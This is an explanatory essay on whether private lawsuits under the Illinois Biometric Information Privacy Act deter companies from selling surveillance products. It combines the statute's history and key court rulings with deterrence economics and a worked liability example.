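# Private lawsuits under privacy law as a deterrent to surveillance products

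## The right to sue and the Illinois biometric privacy law

A private right of action is a provision in a statute that lets individuals sue over violations of it. Without one, only public officials can act against a company that breaks the law, such as a state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. American privacy law relies mostly on this public enforcement. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) counts twenty states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws, none of which gives people a general right to sue. Federal law provides a few narrow rights to sue. Customers can sue a video service that discloses what they watched and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a shop that prints more than the last five digits of their card number on a receipt.

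The best-known exception is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, or BIPA. It governs fingerprints, face scans and similar measurements of the body, and it lets a person whose data a company took without permission claim $1,000 or $5,000 without showing any loss. *Court rulings supercharge Illinois' strongest-in-nation biometric privacy law* (Meisel, 2023) reported that Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle one such case. The law can make companies pay, but it is harder to establish whether the prospect of paying stops them from building, selling or buying surveillance products. That depends a good deal on the details of the right to sue.

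### Public officials and private plaintiffs

One argument for private suits is that officials bring few cases. Patients whose records leak cannot sue under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The Department of Health and Human Services and state attorneys general enforce it, and Scholz's *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022) cites research that found they concentrate on breaches affecting groups of patients. The FTC brings a small number of cases to set an example for everyone else, and admits that it needs more resources to regulate privacy adequately. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in The Record's *Why an Illinois law is at the center of Congress’ debate* that state attorneys general normally have no privacy department, and that those who do have only a couple of lawyers in it.

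Ferrero observes that private plaintiffs have the ability and the incentive to pursue minor violations by companies of any size, while attorneys general go after a few of the worst offenders. *BIPA’s Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses* (2023), a paper from Littler, a law firm that represents employers, describes the same difference but treats it as an advantage of attorneys general, because they reserve litigation for serious violations.

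Public enforcement can also lead to large payments. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. In 2023, Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) told The Record that this law and a similar one in Washington State were "barely worth the paper they're written on". The two states had brought two cases between them by then. The next year, Texas obtained $1.4 billion from Meta, Facebook's parent company, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. Marlow's assessment of the Texas law looks wrong in hindsight, though Texas sued only after private plaintiffs had settled with Facebook over face data.

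Scholz argues for both public and private enforcement, since a regulator can run short of money or political will and a private plaintiff can settle without considering anyone else's interests. BIPA relies on private lawsuits alone, so it goes unenforced if nobody sues. In a passage quoted by the consumer group PIRG, the Illinois Supreme Court noted in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019) that apart from the private right of action "no other enforcement mechanism is available".

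### What makes a small claim worth bringing

A worker whose employer scanned a fingerprint without asking has usually lost no money, or none that anyone could prove, which is a serious obstacle to suing. Scholz notes that many courts have rejected privacy claims because the plaintiffs failed to show harm, yet courts readily find harm when a company loses a trade secret. Statutory damages, which BIPA calls liquidated damages, remove this obstacle. The legislature sets an amount for each violation, and the defendant owes it without proof of financial loss.

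The other difficulty is cost. Each side in an American court normally pays its own lawyers, so a person who wins $1,000 may well end up poorer. Some statutes therefore make the loser pay the winner's legal fees, which lawyers call fee-shifting. Legislatures can also narrow a right to sue. *Private Rights of Action in US Privacy Legislation*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, mentions limiting it to certain violations, or to defendants large enough to defend themselves properly.

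Most of the remaining deterrent comes from the class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. Gilles, in *Class Dismissed*, quotes the US Supreme Court's explanation that small recoveries give no individual a reason to sue alone. If 10,000 workers each have a $1,000 claim against their employer, the claims total $10 million. Lawyers typically take 20 to 40 percent of a BIPA settlement, according to figures Ferrero cites, so they would receive $2 million to $4 million if the case settled for the full amount. The sums grow quickly with consumer products. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reported on a class action that a federal appeals court had just let proceed. At $5,000 a violation, $32.5 billion corresponds to 6.5 million violations.

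Besides awarding money, a court can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction may matter more than money to a plaintiff who objects to the product itself.

### The products

Ordinary businesses buy many of the products at issue. Employers buy biometric time clocks, which workers operate with a finger or a face, partly to prevent "buddy punching", or clocking in for an absent colleague. Shops buy face recognition to keep out people they have caught stealing. Claims Journal's *One State Stands Out in Restricting Corporate Use of Biometrics* (2021) describes a Missouri shop whose door stayed locked until a customer took off her medical mask and looked up at a camera. A computer compared her face with an archive of past customers convicted of crimes in the company's stores before the door unlocked. Other companies sell identity checks that match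 a person's face to a document or an account. Government agencies want these checks too, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *No End in Sight* (2022) recounts that the US tax authority, the IRS, dropped a plan to require face recognition for online logins in 2022 after a public outcry.

Police and intelligence agencies buy different products. Face search looks for a stranger's face in a large collection of pictures. Clearview AI, the company most closely associated with it, captured more than three billion faceprints from online images and sold access to private companies as well as the police, according to the ACLU and the lawyers who sued it, as reported by The Record. Licence plate readers log which car passed where and when. Data brokers sell location records gathered from phones, and spyware makers sell software that secretly copies what is on a phone. BIPA applies most directly to face search.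 Plate numbers and phone locations are not measurements of anyone's body, so suits over those products need another law.

### From a photograph to a face template

A camera image is a grid of coloured dots, and two photographs of one person can differ in almost every dot. Face recognition software therefore converts the image into something easier to compare. It finds the face, then turns and scales it so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions. Modern systems pass the result through a neural network, which produces a list of numbers, often several hundred, called the face template. Engineers train the network on many pictures of many people until it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and very different lists for photographs of different people.

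To compare two faces, the software computes the distance between their templates and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. Unlocking a phone by face takes one comparison, while searching a database for a face takes one for every template in it. The operator chooses the threshold, and a looser one produces more true matches but also more false ones.

Finger scanners in time clocks also store a template, which is a list of numbers, at enrolment and check later scans against it. The Illinois legislature wrote the law's definitions with an earlier product in mind, and those definitions determine whether the law treats the template as biometric data.

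### Pay By Touch and the 2008 Act

Pay By Touch let shoppers link a fingerprint to their bank accounts and pay by touching a sensor at the till. Investors put $340 million into the company and millions of people signed up, according to the law firm Drinker Biddle (2019). But it was in bankruptcy by late 2007 and shut down in March 2008.

The legislative record confirms that this failure prompted the law. In the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008) for May 30, the bill's House sponsor, Kathy Ryg, told members that the company had run the largest fingerprint scan system in Illinois. She said its closure had left thousands of customers of chains such as Jewel-Osco and Shell "wondering what will become of their biometric and financial data", and that a California bankruptcy court had recently approved the sale of the database. *Untag Me*, an article from the Cardozo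 Law Review, gives the same account. The customers had given their fingerprints willingly, but Ryg was worried about where the prints would go next.

Senator Terry Link had introduced the bill that February, and the ACLU's Illinois branch says on its page *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* that it led the initiative. The first version, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2400* (2008), named Pay By Touch in its findings and was much broader than the final law. It covered public agencies, with exceptions for criminal investigations, and let people seek the same damages from them as from companies. It also defined a biometric identifier as any indelible physical characteristic that can uniquely identify someone, and listed fingerprints and face geometry only as examples. By the time of the House vote, Ryg's amendment had removed public agencies and left a study committee to examine government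 use.

The House passed the bill by 113 votes to 0, and nobody spoke except Ryg and the Speaker. It became law on October 3, 2008, according to Plural Policy's *SB 2400*. Littler emphasizes that no member asked about the size of the damages or why individuals rather than the attorney general should enforce the law. That is a fair description of the transcript. Littler also claims that the legislature meant to protect consumers and never considered employers, but this claim is weaker because the Act specifies what form an employee's consent may take.

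### What counts as biometric data

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) protects biometric identifiers and biometric information. Biometric identifiers are fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the iris or retina, and scans of the geometry of a face or hand. Biometric information is any information based on such an identifier and used to identify an individual, "regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared". The Act applies only to private entities, not to state or local agencies. It also exempts contractors while they work for those agencies, financial institutions under federal privacy rules, patient data, and some other health care uses.

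Littler argues that time clocks fall outside these definitions because they store only an encrypted template, not an image of the fingerprint, and nobody could realistically reconstruct the fingerprint from it. The technical claims rest largely on statements by Kronos, which makes such clocks. Even if they are accurate, the legal conclusion does not follow, because a template is information converted from a fingerprint to recognise its owner, which is very nearly the statutory wording.

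The Act is harder to apply to photographs because it says they are not biometric identifiers and that biometric information excludes anything derived from an excluded item. Read literally, this might exempt every company that makes templates from pictures instead of live faces. Federal judges have generally read the Act more broadly, treating the template as a scan of face geometry whatever its source. In 2016, Link himself sponsored a bill to exclude photographs posted online. Meisel says it would have ended the Facebook case, but it failed. Plaintiffs are still bringing claims over photographs. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* reports a proposed class action over face pictures that users upload to a chatbot for editing.

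Companies have had more success arguing that their data cannot identify anyone. In June 2024, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Zellmer v. Meta* that BIPA did not cover a "face signature" because it could reveal at most a person's age and gender, not their identity. Some lower courts have since held that BIPA applies only if the company collecting the data can itself identify people. Ferrero objects that a company could then scan strangers and pass the results to another firm that can name them, without being liable. Ferrero argues that the test should be whether anyone could use the data to identify the person. The choice between these readings matters a great deal for face search, because the people in the database are mostly strangers to the company.

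### Duties and remedies

In section 15 the Illinois General Assembly set out five duties:

- **(a) Retention.** A company that holds biometric data must publish a written policy for destroying it, either once the data has served its original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.
- **(b) Notice and release.** Before it collects or buys the data, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must obtain a written release. An electronic signature will do, and an employer may make the release a condition of the job.
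- **(c) Sale.** The company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
- **(d) Disclosure.** It may not pass the data on unless the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction that the person asked for, or a law, warrant or subpoena requires it.
- **(e) Security.** It must protect the data with reasonable care by the standards of its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information such as account numbers.

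Under most of the law, a company can do nearly anything with the data if the person consents. But the ban on sale has no exception for consent, and it addresses the Pay By Touch problem most directly.

The law's duties are harder to meet for some products than for others. State Representative Ann Williams, who defends the law, told Meisel that compliance is "not difficult". That seems right for a time clock, because the employer knows every worker by name and can add a form to the hiring papers. The Missouri shop would need a signature from each customer before using the camera on them. A company that gathers strangers' faces from the internet has no practical way to ask them for a release, so the requirement is almost a ban for that company, although the law contains no explicit ban.

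Section 20 gives "any person aggrieved" by a violation the right to sue. A winning plaintiff may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation, meaning one that reasonable care would have avoided, or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if it is larger. The court may also award legal fees, including expert witness costs, and grant an injunction. The damages apply to "each violation", a phrase that later caused much trouble and that the legislature qualified in 2024.

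For years hardly anyone sued under the Act. Ferrero dates the first suits to 2015, when a federal judge in Illinois wrote that he knew of no court that had yet interpreted it. Several thousand suits have followed. Meisel attributes the delay partly to technology, since biometric time clocks and face-recognising cameras were rare in 2008, and partly to the time it took for lawyers such as Jay Edelson of Chicago, who sued Facebook in 2015, to show others what suits under the Act could achieve.

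The second explanation probably deserves more weight than it usually gets. Illinois has had a genetic privacy law with a similar right to sue since 1998, but plaintiffs rarely used it until 2023, when lawyers who had watched the BIPA cases filed more than fifty suits. BIPA's damages were the same in 2009 as in 2019, but in 2009 a company that ignored the Act ran almost no risk of a suit.

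## How the prospect of lawsuits enters the cost of a product

Economists hold that how strongly a law deters depends on both the size of the penalty and the chance of paying it. The modern version of this theory comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker argues that people break a law when they expect to gain more that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Their expectation depends on the gain from the offence, the probability of conviction (p), and the punishment (f), which Becker expresses as a sum of money.

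Only p times f matters to someone indifferent to risk, so a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 fine deters them as much as a 50 percent chance of a $20,000 fine. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery, and it applies easily to a company deciding whether to sell a product that may break a privacy law.

A cautious company would fear the $100,000 fine more, because a loss that size might ruin it. Becker thought criminals, by contrast, like risk, which in his model follows if certain detection deters them more than severe punishment. Experienced judges believed it did, and estimates for seven felonies supported this view. But the felonies included burglary and car theft, so this is weak evidence about company boards. A class action is a rare and very large loss, and a cautious board may respond to it more strongly than multiplying its probability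 by its size would suggest.

If violators often escape, a penalty equal to the harm is too small to deter them. The penalty should instead equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, an idea that *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) traces to Jeremy Bentham. A violation that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25 percent chance of detection calls for a $4,000 fine. The violator then expects to pay $1,000 and goes ahead only if the gain is larger than the harm. A $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection has the same effect and saves the state money on investigators. This reasoning makes damages of $1,000 for one fingerprint look less strange, but whether they are justified depends partly on how often companies escape.

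### A formula for a class action

Becker's punishment f needs some unpacking before it fits a class action, where the bill depends on how many people the company affected and on what the two sides' lawyers agree. A simple adaptation is:

C = p(N·d·r + L + B)

C is the expected liability, which a company should count among the costs of the product. The other terms are:

- p, the chance that somebody sues. It depends on whether people find out about the violation and whether a lawyer thinks the case worth taking.
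- N, the number of people affected. Only people whom the law protects count, so a national product may have a small N under a state law.
- d, the statutory damages for each person. If a court counts every scan as a violation, d can be many times larger than BIPA's $1,000 or $5,000.
- r, the share of the statutory maximum that the company actually pays, averaged over the suits it wins, loses and settles.
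- L, the cost of defence, including lawyers, expert witnesses and the staff who search for documents. The company normally bears this cost even if it wins.
- B, the business that the company would lose to an injunction, weighted by the chance that the court grants one.

In an invented example, a company plans to sell Illinois shops a camera that recognises returning customers, and expects a profit of $3 million before legal costs. The camera will scan 200,000 people who have not given written consent. At $1,000 each, the statutory maximum is $200 million, but the company's lawyers expect to spend $2 million on the defence and then settle for a tenth of the maximum, $20 million. They do not expect an injunction, so B is zero. A suit would therefore cost $22 million.

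| Chance of a suit (p) | Expected liability (C) | Expected profit minus C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $5.5 million | −$2.5 million |
| 0.02 | $0.44 million | $2.56 million |

The company should drop the plan if it puts the chance of a suit at 25 percent and go ahead if it puts it at 2 percent, with the break-even point at about 14 percent. The settlement rate matters almost as much. With a 25 percent chance of a suit, expected liability falls to exactly $3 million if the company can settle for 5 percent of the maximum instead of 10. The sum that deters can also be far smaller than the $1,000 per person set by the statute. If the company settles at 10 percent, it expects to pay $25 per person when the chance of a suit is 25 percent and $2 when it is 2 percent, apart from defence costs.

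A larger N also tends to raise p, because lawyers choose cases partly by the fee they expect. The lawyers who sued this company would earn $4 million to $8 million at the usual 20 to 40 percent of a settlement. If the camera had scanned only 200 people, the settlement would be $20,000 and the fee at most $8,000, and few lawyers would take the case. A product that affects few people may therefore run almost no risk of being sued.

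Individual suits are even less promising. In *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) consider a case in which a plaintiff pays $2,500 to sue plus 30 cents for every dollar at stake, and so would sue only if at least $3,572 was at stake. On those figures, nobody would bring an individual claim for $1,000 unless the court was likely to make the defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyer.

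### Four ways for a company to respond

A company that finds its expected liability too high can comply with the law. Suppose the camera company could get a signed release from every customer for $500,000 in total. If the chance of a suit were 25 percent, the releases would remove an expected loss of $5.5 million, far more than they cost. If the chance were 2 percent, they would remove an expected loss of only $440,000, so the company would make more money by ignoring the law. A company in 2009 faced something like the 2 percent case.

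A company can also redesign the product. For example, a camera could count visitors without recognising them, and a time clock could read a card instead of a fingerprint. Redesigning makes sense when the feature that creates the liability adds less to profit than to expected cost. Data that cannot identify anyone may fall outside BIPA, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Zellmer*.

The camera company could also withdraw from Illinois, giving up its $3 million there and keeping its sales everywhere else. Withdrawal is harder for a company that collects photos of faces from the internet. It can turn away customers in Illinois, but the faces of Illinois residents will still be in its database, and it may not know which ones they are.

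Finally, the company can look for exempt customers. BIPA excludes contractors while they work for state and local agencies, so the company might offer the same camera to a city police department. This option does the least for people who object to the product itself, because the camera stays on the market and is used by police, who have the power to arrest them.

Only some of these responses take a surveillance product off the market, and they may do so in only one state. High expected liability is therefore a reason to expect a company to change its behaviour, but it is a poor predictor of how.

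### Hidden collection and insolvent companies

Private suits deter too little when people do not know whom to sue. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, use this to explain why societies leave some laws to private plaintiffs and others to the police. Private enforcement works for broken contracts and car collisions because the victim usually knows who the wrongdoer is and the wrongdoer can pay. Burglary is left to the police because the victim does not know the burglar, who probably has no money anyway.

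People know about some surveillance products that are used on them but not others. Workers know that their employer scans their fingers, but people whose photographs a company has copied from the internet will probably never notice. The chance of a lawsuit is therefore probably lowest for the most hidden products, which is the opposite of what most legislators would want.

Higher damages can make up for a low chance of a suit only to a point. In the camera example, with a 2 percent chance of a suit, damages would have to reach $7,400 a person for expected liability to equal the profit, which is more than BIPA allows even for a reckless violation. As damages rise, more companies also become unable to pay them.

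*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people and companies behave when they could owe more than they own. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, and so treats the liability as if it were $30,000. Companies do the same. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people. The utility may also spend too little on safety after building the plant.

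In the formula, this caps the cost of a suit. Suppose the camera company is a start-up worth $8 million, including its profit from the camera. A suit that would cost a richer company $22 million can cost the start-up only $8 million. With a 25 percent chance of a suit, the start-up's expected liability is $2 million, less than the $3 million profit, so it goes ahead with the camera even though the richer company would not.

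The start-up would still gain by spending $500,000 on releases, because they would remove an expected loss of $2 million. Shavell argues that, in general, having few assets does less to weaken a company's incentive to take care when taking care lets it escape liability completely. Insolvency therefore weakens deterrence most where compliance is impractical, as it is for a company that collects data on strangers' faces.

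Shavell considers several remedies, none of which works perfectly:

- The state can make companies buy liability insurance, so that they pay for the risk through their premiums. They have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. But if the insurer cannot check how careful its customer is, the customer may become less careful.
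- The state can require a minimum level of assets, though this also keeps out small companies that could have paid for the average harm they cause.
- Courts can extend liability to others who have money and some control over the company, such as a parent corporation.
- Regulators can impose safety rules directly, if they know enough to write good ones. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, but they are expensive to impose.

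Surveillance vendors often sell to employers and shops that are richer than they are, so one option is to make those customers liable too. A court can also issue an injunction ordering a company to stop using a database, even if the company couldn't pay damages. For a start-up with a single product, an injunction may be a more serious threat than damages.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) uses four considerations to choose between lawsuits and regulation: whether violators escape suit because the violation is hidden, whether they can pay, what administration costs, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk. On this basis, lawsuits look well suited to time clocks, because workers know they are using them and the employers who would be sued are often solvent. Secret face databases have more in common with pollution and other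 health hazards, for which Shavell favours direct regulation. Most legislatures need not choose between the two, and a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that using both is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and some defendants escape suit or cannot pay.

### Damages that exceed the harm

The same theory explains how private suits can deter too much. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that damages should ordinarily exceed the harm only if the wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. An employer who openly scans workers' fingers is less likely to escape liability than a company that secretly copies photographs. Yet BIPA sets damages at $1,000 for both if they were negligent. That amount can easily be too high for the employer and too low for the company. This seems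 a more serious criticism of the Act than the fact that $1,000 exceeds most people's losses.

Excessive damages matter less if compliance is cheap. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $700 precaution would prevent $1,000 of harm, and the law punishes only companies that fail to take it. A company with a 25 percent chance of being caught would spend the $700 to avoid a $4,000 fine. It would spend the same amount if the fine were $40,000. By this reasoning, excessive damages do little harm to an employer who can avoid them with a form. They do more harm when courts make mistakes or a company cannot tell what the law requires. A company unsure whether a photo-sorting feature counts as a scan of face geometry may remove it, even if users like it and it injures nobody.

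*Deterrence and Damages* examines the rule that damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment. In most settings that probability falls as the defendant behaves better, though the rule is often applied as if it were fixed. The article therefore distinguishes a multiplier based on each defendant's own probability of punishment from one based on the average. Statutory damages resemble the average kind, since the legislature sets one figure in advance. With a fixed figure, a company that improves its procedures commits fewer violations and is also less likely to pay for the rest, so it may spend more on precautions than the harm justifies.

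A legislature may set a high penalty so that fewer offenders need to be caught. Landes and Posner also argue that private enforcers will respond by spending more on catching offenders, because the penalty is their reward, so the chance of punishment rises as well. BIPA's history fits this fairly well, although lawyers took years to notice the reward.

Private enforcers also lack a reason to show restraint. Legislators cannot precisely describe the conduct they want to forbid, so most rules catch some harmless behaviour. Police officers and building inspectors deal with this by overlooking minor violations, which Landes and Posner count as an advantage of public enforcement. A lawyer who can make money from a minor violation will sue over it. If an employer told workers all about a fingerprint clock but never collected their signatures, an attorney general might take no action, but a class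 action lawyer might sue.

The strength of this objection to private suits depends on how well public officials would enforce the law instead. Landes and Posner compare private enforcers with an ideal public agency, but acknowledge that real agencies may be worse. They suggest that legislatures deliberately keep agencies' budgets small to prevent excessive enforcement. Their example is the US tax authority, which repeatedly told Congress that extra spending on enforcement would bring in far more than it cost. This explanation is plausible for taxes, but it is harder to believe that legislators had this in mind when they left state attorneys general with a couple of privacy lawyers or none.

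Litigation itself is also expensive. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that the American tort system, which handles claims for injuries and other civil wrongs, consumes about a dollar in legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Lower damages reduce spending on lawyers, so the best level of damages may be below the harm. In one of their examples, the harm is $10,000 and the best award is $5,459. If damages hardly affect behaviour, because regulation or market pressure already keeps companies careful, the best award may be zero. That condition does not fit Illinois very well, because BIPA has no public enforcer and people seldom choose the camera that scans them.

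### The case for private suits in privacy law

Some of the strongest supporters of privacy litigation accept much of this criticism. Citron and Solove (2022), two law professors, want courts to stop demanding proof of harm in every privacy case. According to a review of their article on Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship, they separate compensation from deterrence. A court has to know what people lost in order to compensate them, but if the purpose is to deter, it is more useful to ask, as Polinsky and Shavell do, what amount of damages would deter best. But a post on Solove's blog, TeachPrivacy, concedes that class actions "often enrich lawyers but fail to achieve meaningful deterrence". It adds that a company may hold data on tens of millions of people, so even small damages for each could bankrupt it without giving anyone much.

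The formula shows how both complaints can be true, even though they seem to conflict. A large N can make the total ruinous even when d is small. But in a class action the lawyer in effect controls the claims, and Landes and Posner consider the court's supervision rather weak. A lawyer who prefers a quick fee to a long trial may accept a small share of the statutory maximum, which lowers r and so reduces deterrence. The lawyer's fee itself matters much less for deterrence, since the company pays the same amount whoever receives it.

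Scholz argues more broadly that money is only part of the benefit of private lawsuits. Private plaintiffs know things about companies' conduct that officials do not. Their suits also lead to discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. When a company collects data secretly, documents from one suit may reveal violations that nobody outside the company knew about, making another suit more likely. Discovery cannot help if a product is so secret that nobody files the first suit.

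Deterrence also depends on the remedy. *Privacy Remedies* (Scholz, 2019) argues that privacy rights mean little without accessible and proportional remedies, and favours restitution, which makes the defendant give up what it gained. This avoids the need to put a price on a stolen fingerprint or face. But restitution alone deters only when a suit is likely. If the camera company had to surrender its $3 million profit and pay $2 million for its defence, a 25 percent chance of a suit would cost it an expected $1.25 million, which is less than the profit. Statutory damages can exceed the profit, and so can make up for the cases in which companies are never sued.

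*Privacy Qui Tam* proposes combining public and private enforcement. In a qui tam action, a private person sues over an injury to society as a whole and keeps a portion of the recovery. The plaintiff does not face the same obstacles as someone suing over a personal loss. The arrangement also separates what the company pays from what the enforcer earns, so a legislature could set a penalty high enough to deter without giving lawyers an equally large reason to sue. Landes and Posner consider a similar device, a tax on private enforcers, but point out that if the enforcer receives much less than the company would have to pay, both can do better by settling quietly for a sum in between.

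## Who can sue, in which court, and how often they do

The chance of a suit, p in the formula for expected liability, depends first on what a person must have suffered before a court will hear the case. BIPA lets "any person aggrieved" sue. For the law's first ten years, it was unclear whether that included someone whose fingerprint a company took without permission and then did nothing with.

### The season pass at Six Flags

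In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son Alexander a season pass to Six Flags Great America, an amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois, before a school trip. To finish signing up, he had to scan his thumb and collect a card, which together would let him in on later visits. When he came home, his mother asked for the paperwork, and he said there was none because the park did "it all by fingerprint now". The park had not told either of them in writing why it wanted the print or how long it would keep it, and neither had signed a release. Alexander never went back, but the park kept his print. This account comes from the complaint, which the courts had to accept as true at that stage.

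Rosenbach sued on behalf of her son Alexander and other pass holders, asking for damages and an injunction. On appeal, Six Flags did not dispute that it had violated the Act, but argued that Alexander had suffered no other injury. In 2017 an Illinois appellate court agreed that a "technical" violation alone did not make anyone aggrieved. Business groups backed this reading before the state's highest court. One of them, the Internet Association (2018), which represented online companies, argued that the text of the Act required an actual injury.

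In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading. It first compared BIPA with other Illinois statutes. The state's consumer fraud law lets people sue only if they have suffered actual damage, so the legislature knew how to require damage when it wanted to. The AIDS Confidentiality Act, like BIPA, gives anyone "aggrieved" a right to sue, and plaintiffs under that law need not prove damage.

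BIPA does not define "aggrieved", so the court then looked to the word's established meaning. Illinois judges had held since 1913 that a person is aggrieved "when a legal right is invaded", and the court presumed that legislators knew this in 2008. BIPA gives people a right to control their biometric data, and the duties in section 15 define that right. A company that fails to give notice and obtain a release has therefore already taken away the power to refuse, which the Act protects.

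Finally, the court considered the Act's purpose. A fingerprint cannot be changed after a leak, so the legislature wanted to prevent misuse instead of compensating people afterwards. The court reasoned that companies have "the strongest possible incentive" to comply if they can be held liable without proof of injury. It cited no evidence for this, and its assumption that compliance "should not be difficult" is more plausible for a ticket office than for a face search company. The statutory comparison and the settled meaning of "aggrieved" would support the result without the argument about incentives.

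*Rosenbach* made suits more likely by letting people sue without a provable loss and by making their claims much easier to combine. If every pass holder had to prove a separate injury, a judge would have to examine thousands of them individually, which is a common reason for refusing to let a class action go ahead. After the ruling, a company's own enrolment records could establish most of what the class had to show.

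### The same claim in federal court

Federal courts, by contrast, require a plaintiff to have a concrete injury, even if a statute gives a right to sue. The US Supreme Court bases this rule on the Constitution, which limits federal courts to real disputes. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a people-search website whose profile of him wrongly said that he was married and well off and had a graduate degree. The Court held that a procedural violation of the law on credit reports was not enough by itself, and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether he had suffered a concrete injury.

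*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made the test stricter. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court let only those people recover damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 alerts had stayed in the bureau's files, where, in the majority's view, they harmed nobody. An unused face template in a company's database is much like those unsent alerts, though the person in the database can at least argue that the company took something without asking.

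State courts do not have to follow this test, but a company sued in state court may be able to move the case to federal court, which is called removal. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 usually allows removal of a class action if more than $5 million is at stake and at least one class member comes from a different state than the company. If the federal court then finds no concrete injury, it sends the case back to state court.

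The personal injury requirement in federal court can split a single lawsuit, as in *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020). The vending machines at Christine Bryant's workplace did not take cash, so buyers opened an account with a fingerprint. She sued in state court, and the vending company moved the case to federal court. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, held that taking her print without informed consent had injured her by depriving her of a chance to decide, so that claim could stay in federal court. She had also complained that the company published no policy on destroying the data. The court held that federal courts could not hear this claim, because the company owed that duty to the public at large, and breaching it had not injured her in particular.

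Plaintiffs' lawyers soon used this distinction. In *Thornley v. Clearview AI*, decided in January 2021, the plaintiffs sued the face search company only under BIPA's ban on selling biometric data, and defined their class as people "who suffered no injury" beyond the violation itself. Clearview moved the case to federal court. In a reversal of the usual positions, the company then argued that the plaintiffs had suffered a concrete injury, and the plaintiffs argued that they had not. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the plaintiffs and returned the case to state court. According to Biometric Update's *Appeals court will not reconsider sending biometric privacy suit against Clearview AI*, the court later refused to revisit the decision, holding that plaintiffs may tailor their claims if they do so in good faith. Judge David Hamilton, who agreed with the result, wrote that the BIPA cases gave no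 predictable rule for who has standing.

Biometric Update also summarised advice from defence lawyers at Dechert. They suggested that a company wait to challenge standing until the judge decides whether to approve the class, because members without an injury might then have to drop out. This could reduce N, the number of people with claims, without the company having to argue that it had hurt anyone.

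For BIPA claims, federal standing affects where a company is sued much more than whether it is sued. If a company persuades a federal judge that nobody was injured, the case goes back to an Illinois court, where *Rosenbach* applies, and the company has paid legal fees for the federal proceedings. Justice Clarence Thomas made a similar point in his *TransUnion* dissent, writing that the decision might be a "pyrrhic victory" for the credit bureau because such class actions would move to state courts.

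Standing is no more predictable under other privacy laws. *VIDEO – DMCAR Trend #4* (Maatman and Riley, 2026), an annual review from the defence firm Duane Morris, describes two California cases about pixels, the pieces of code that report a website visitor's activity to companies such as TikTok. In September 2025 a federal judge found no concrete injury in a suit against the shoe company Converse. Seven weeks later another judge let a suit against Adidas proceed, because visitors had lost control of their information.

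### Deadlines, arbitration clauses and state borders

A right to sue is worth less if it expires before people learn of the violation. BIPA sets no deadline, but the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers, Inc.* (2023) that people have five years to bring any claim under the Act, the state's default for laws that set no deadline. Jorome Tims had sued a former employer over a fingerprint time clock. The employer argued for the one-year limit that Illinois applies to libel, slander and the "publication of matter violating the right of privacy". An appellate court had allowed one year for claims about selling or disclosing data and five years for the rest.

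The court wanted a single, predictable rule, but it also reasoned that the deadline for libel is short because people usually find out quickly when somebody damages their reputation in public, whereas it is unclear "when or if" they would discover that a company had disclosed their biometric data. For hidden products, a longer deadline partly offsets the low chance of detection, though it does not help a person who never finds out.

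The deadline also affects how many people a suit can cover. Suppose an employer hires 100 people a year and scans each one's finger on the first day without a release. With a one-year limit, a class action over those first scans could cover 100 people, and at $1,000 each the claims would total $100,000. With a five-year limit, it could cover 500 people with claims totaling $500,000, which makes the case far more attractive to a lawyer paid a share of the recovery. The law firm Troutman warned its clients of this effect after the ruling. However, the appellate court had already allowed five years for claims about missing consent, so the final decision increased potential liability most for companies that sell or share data.

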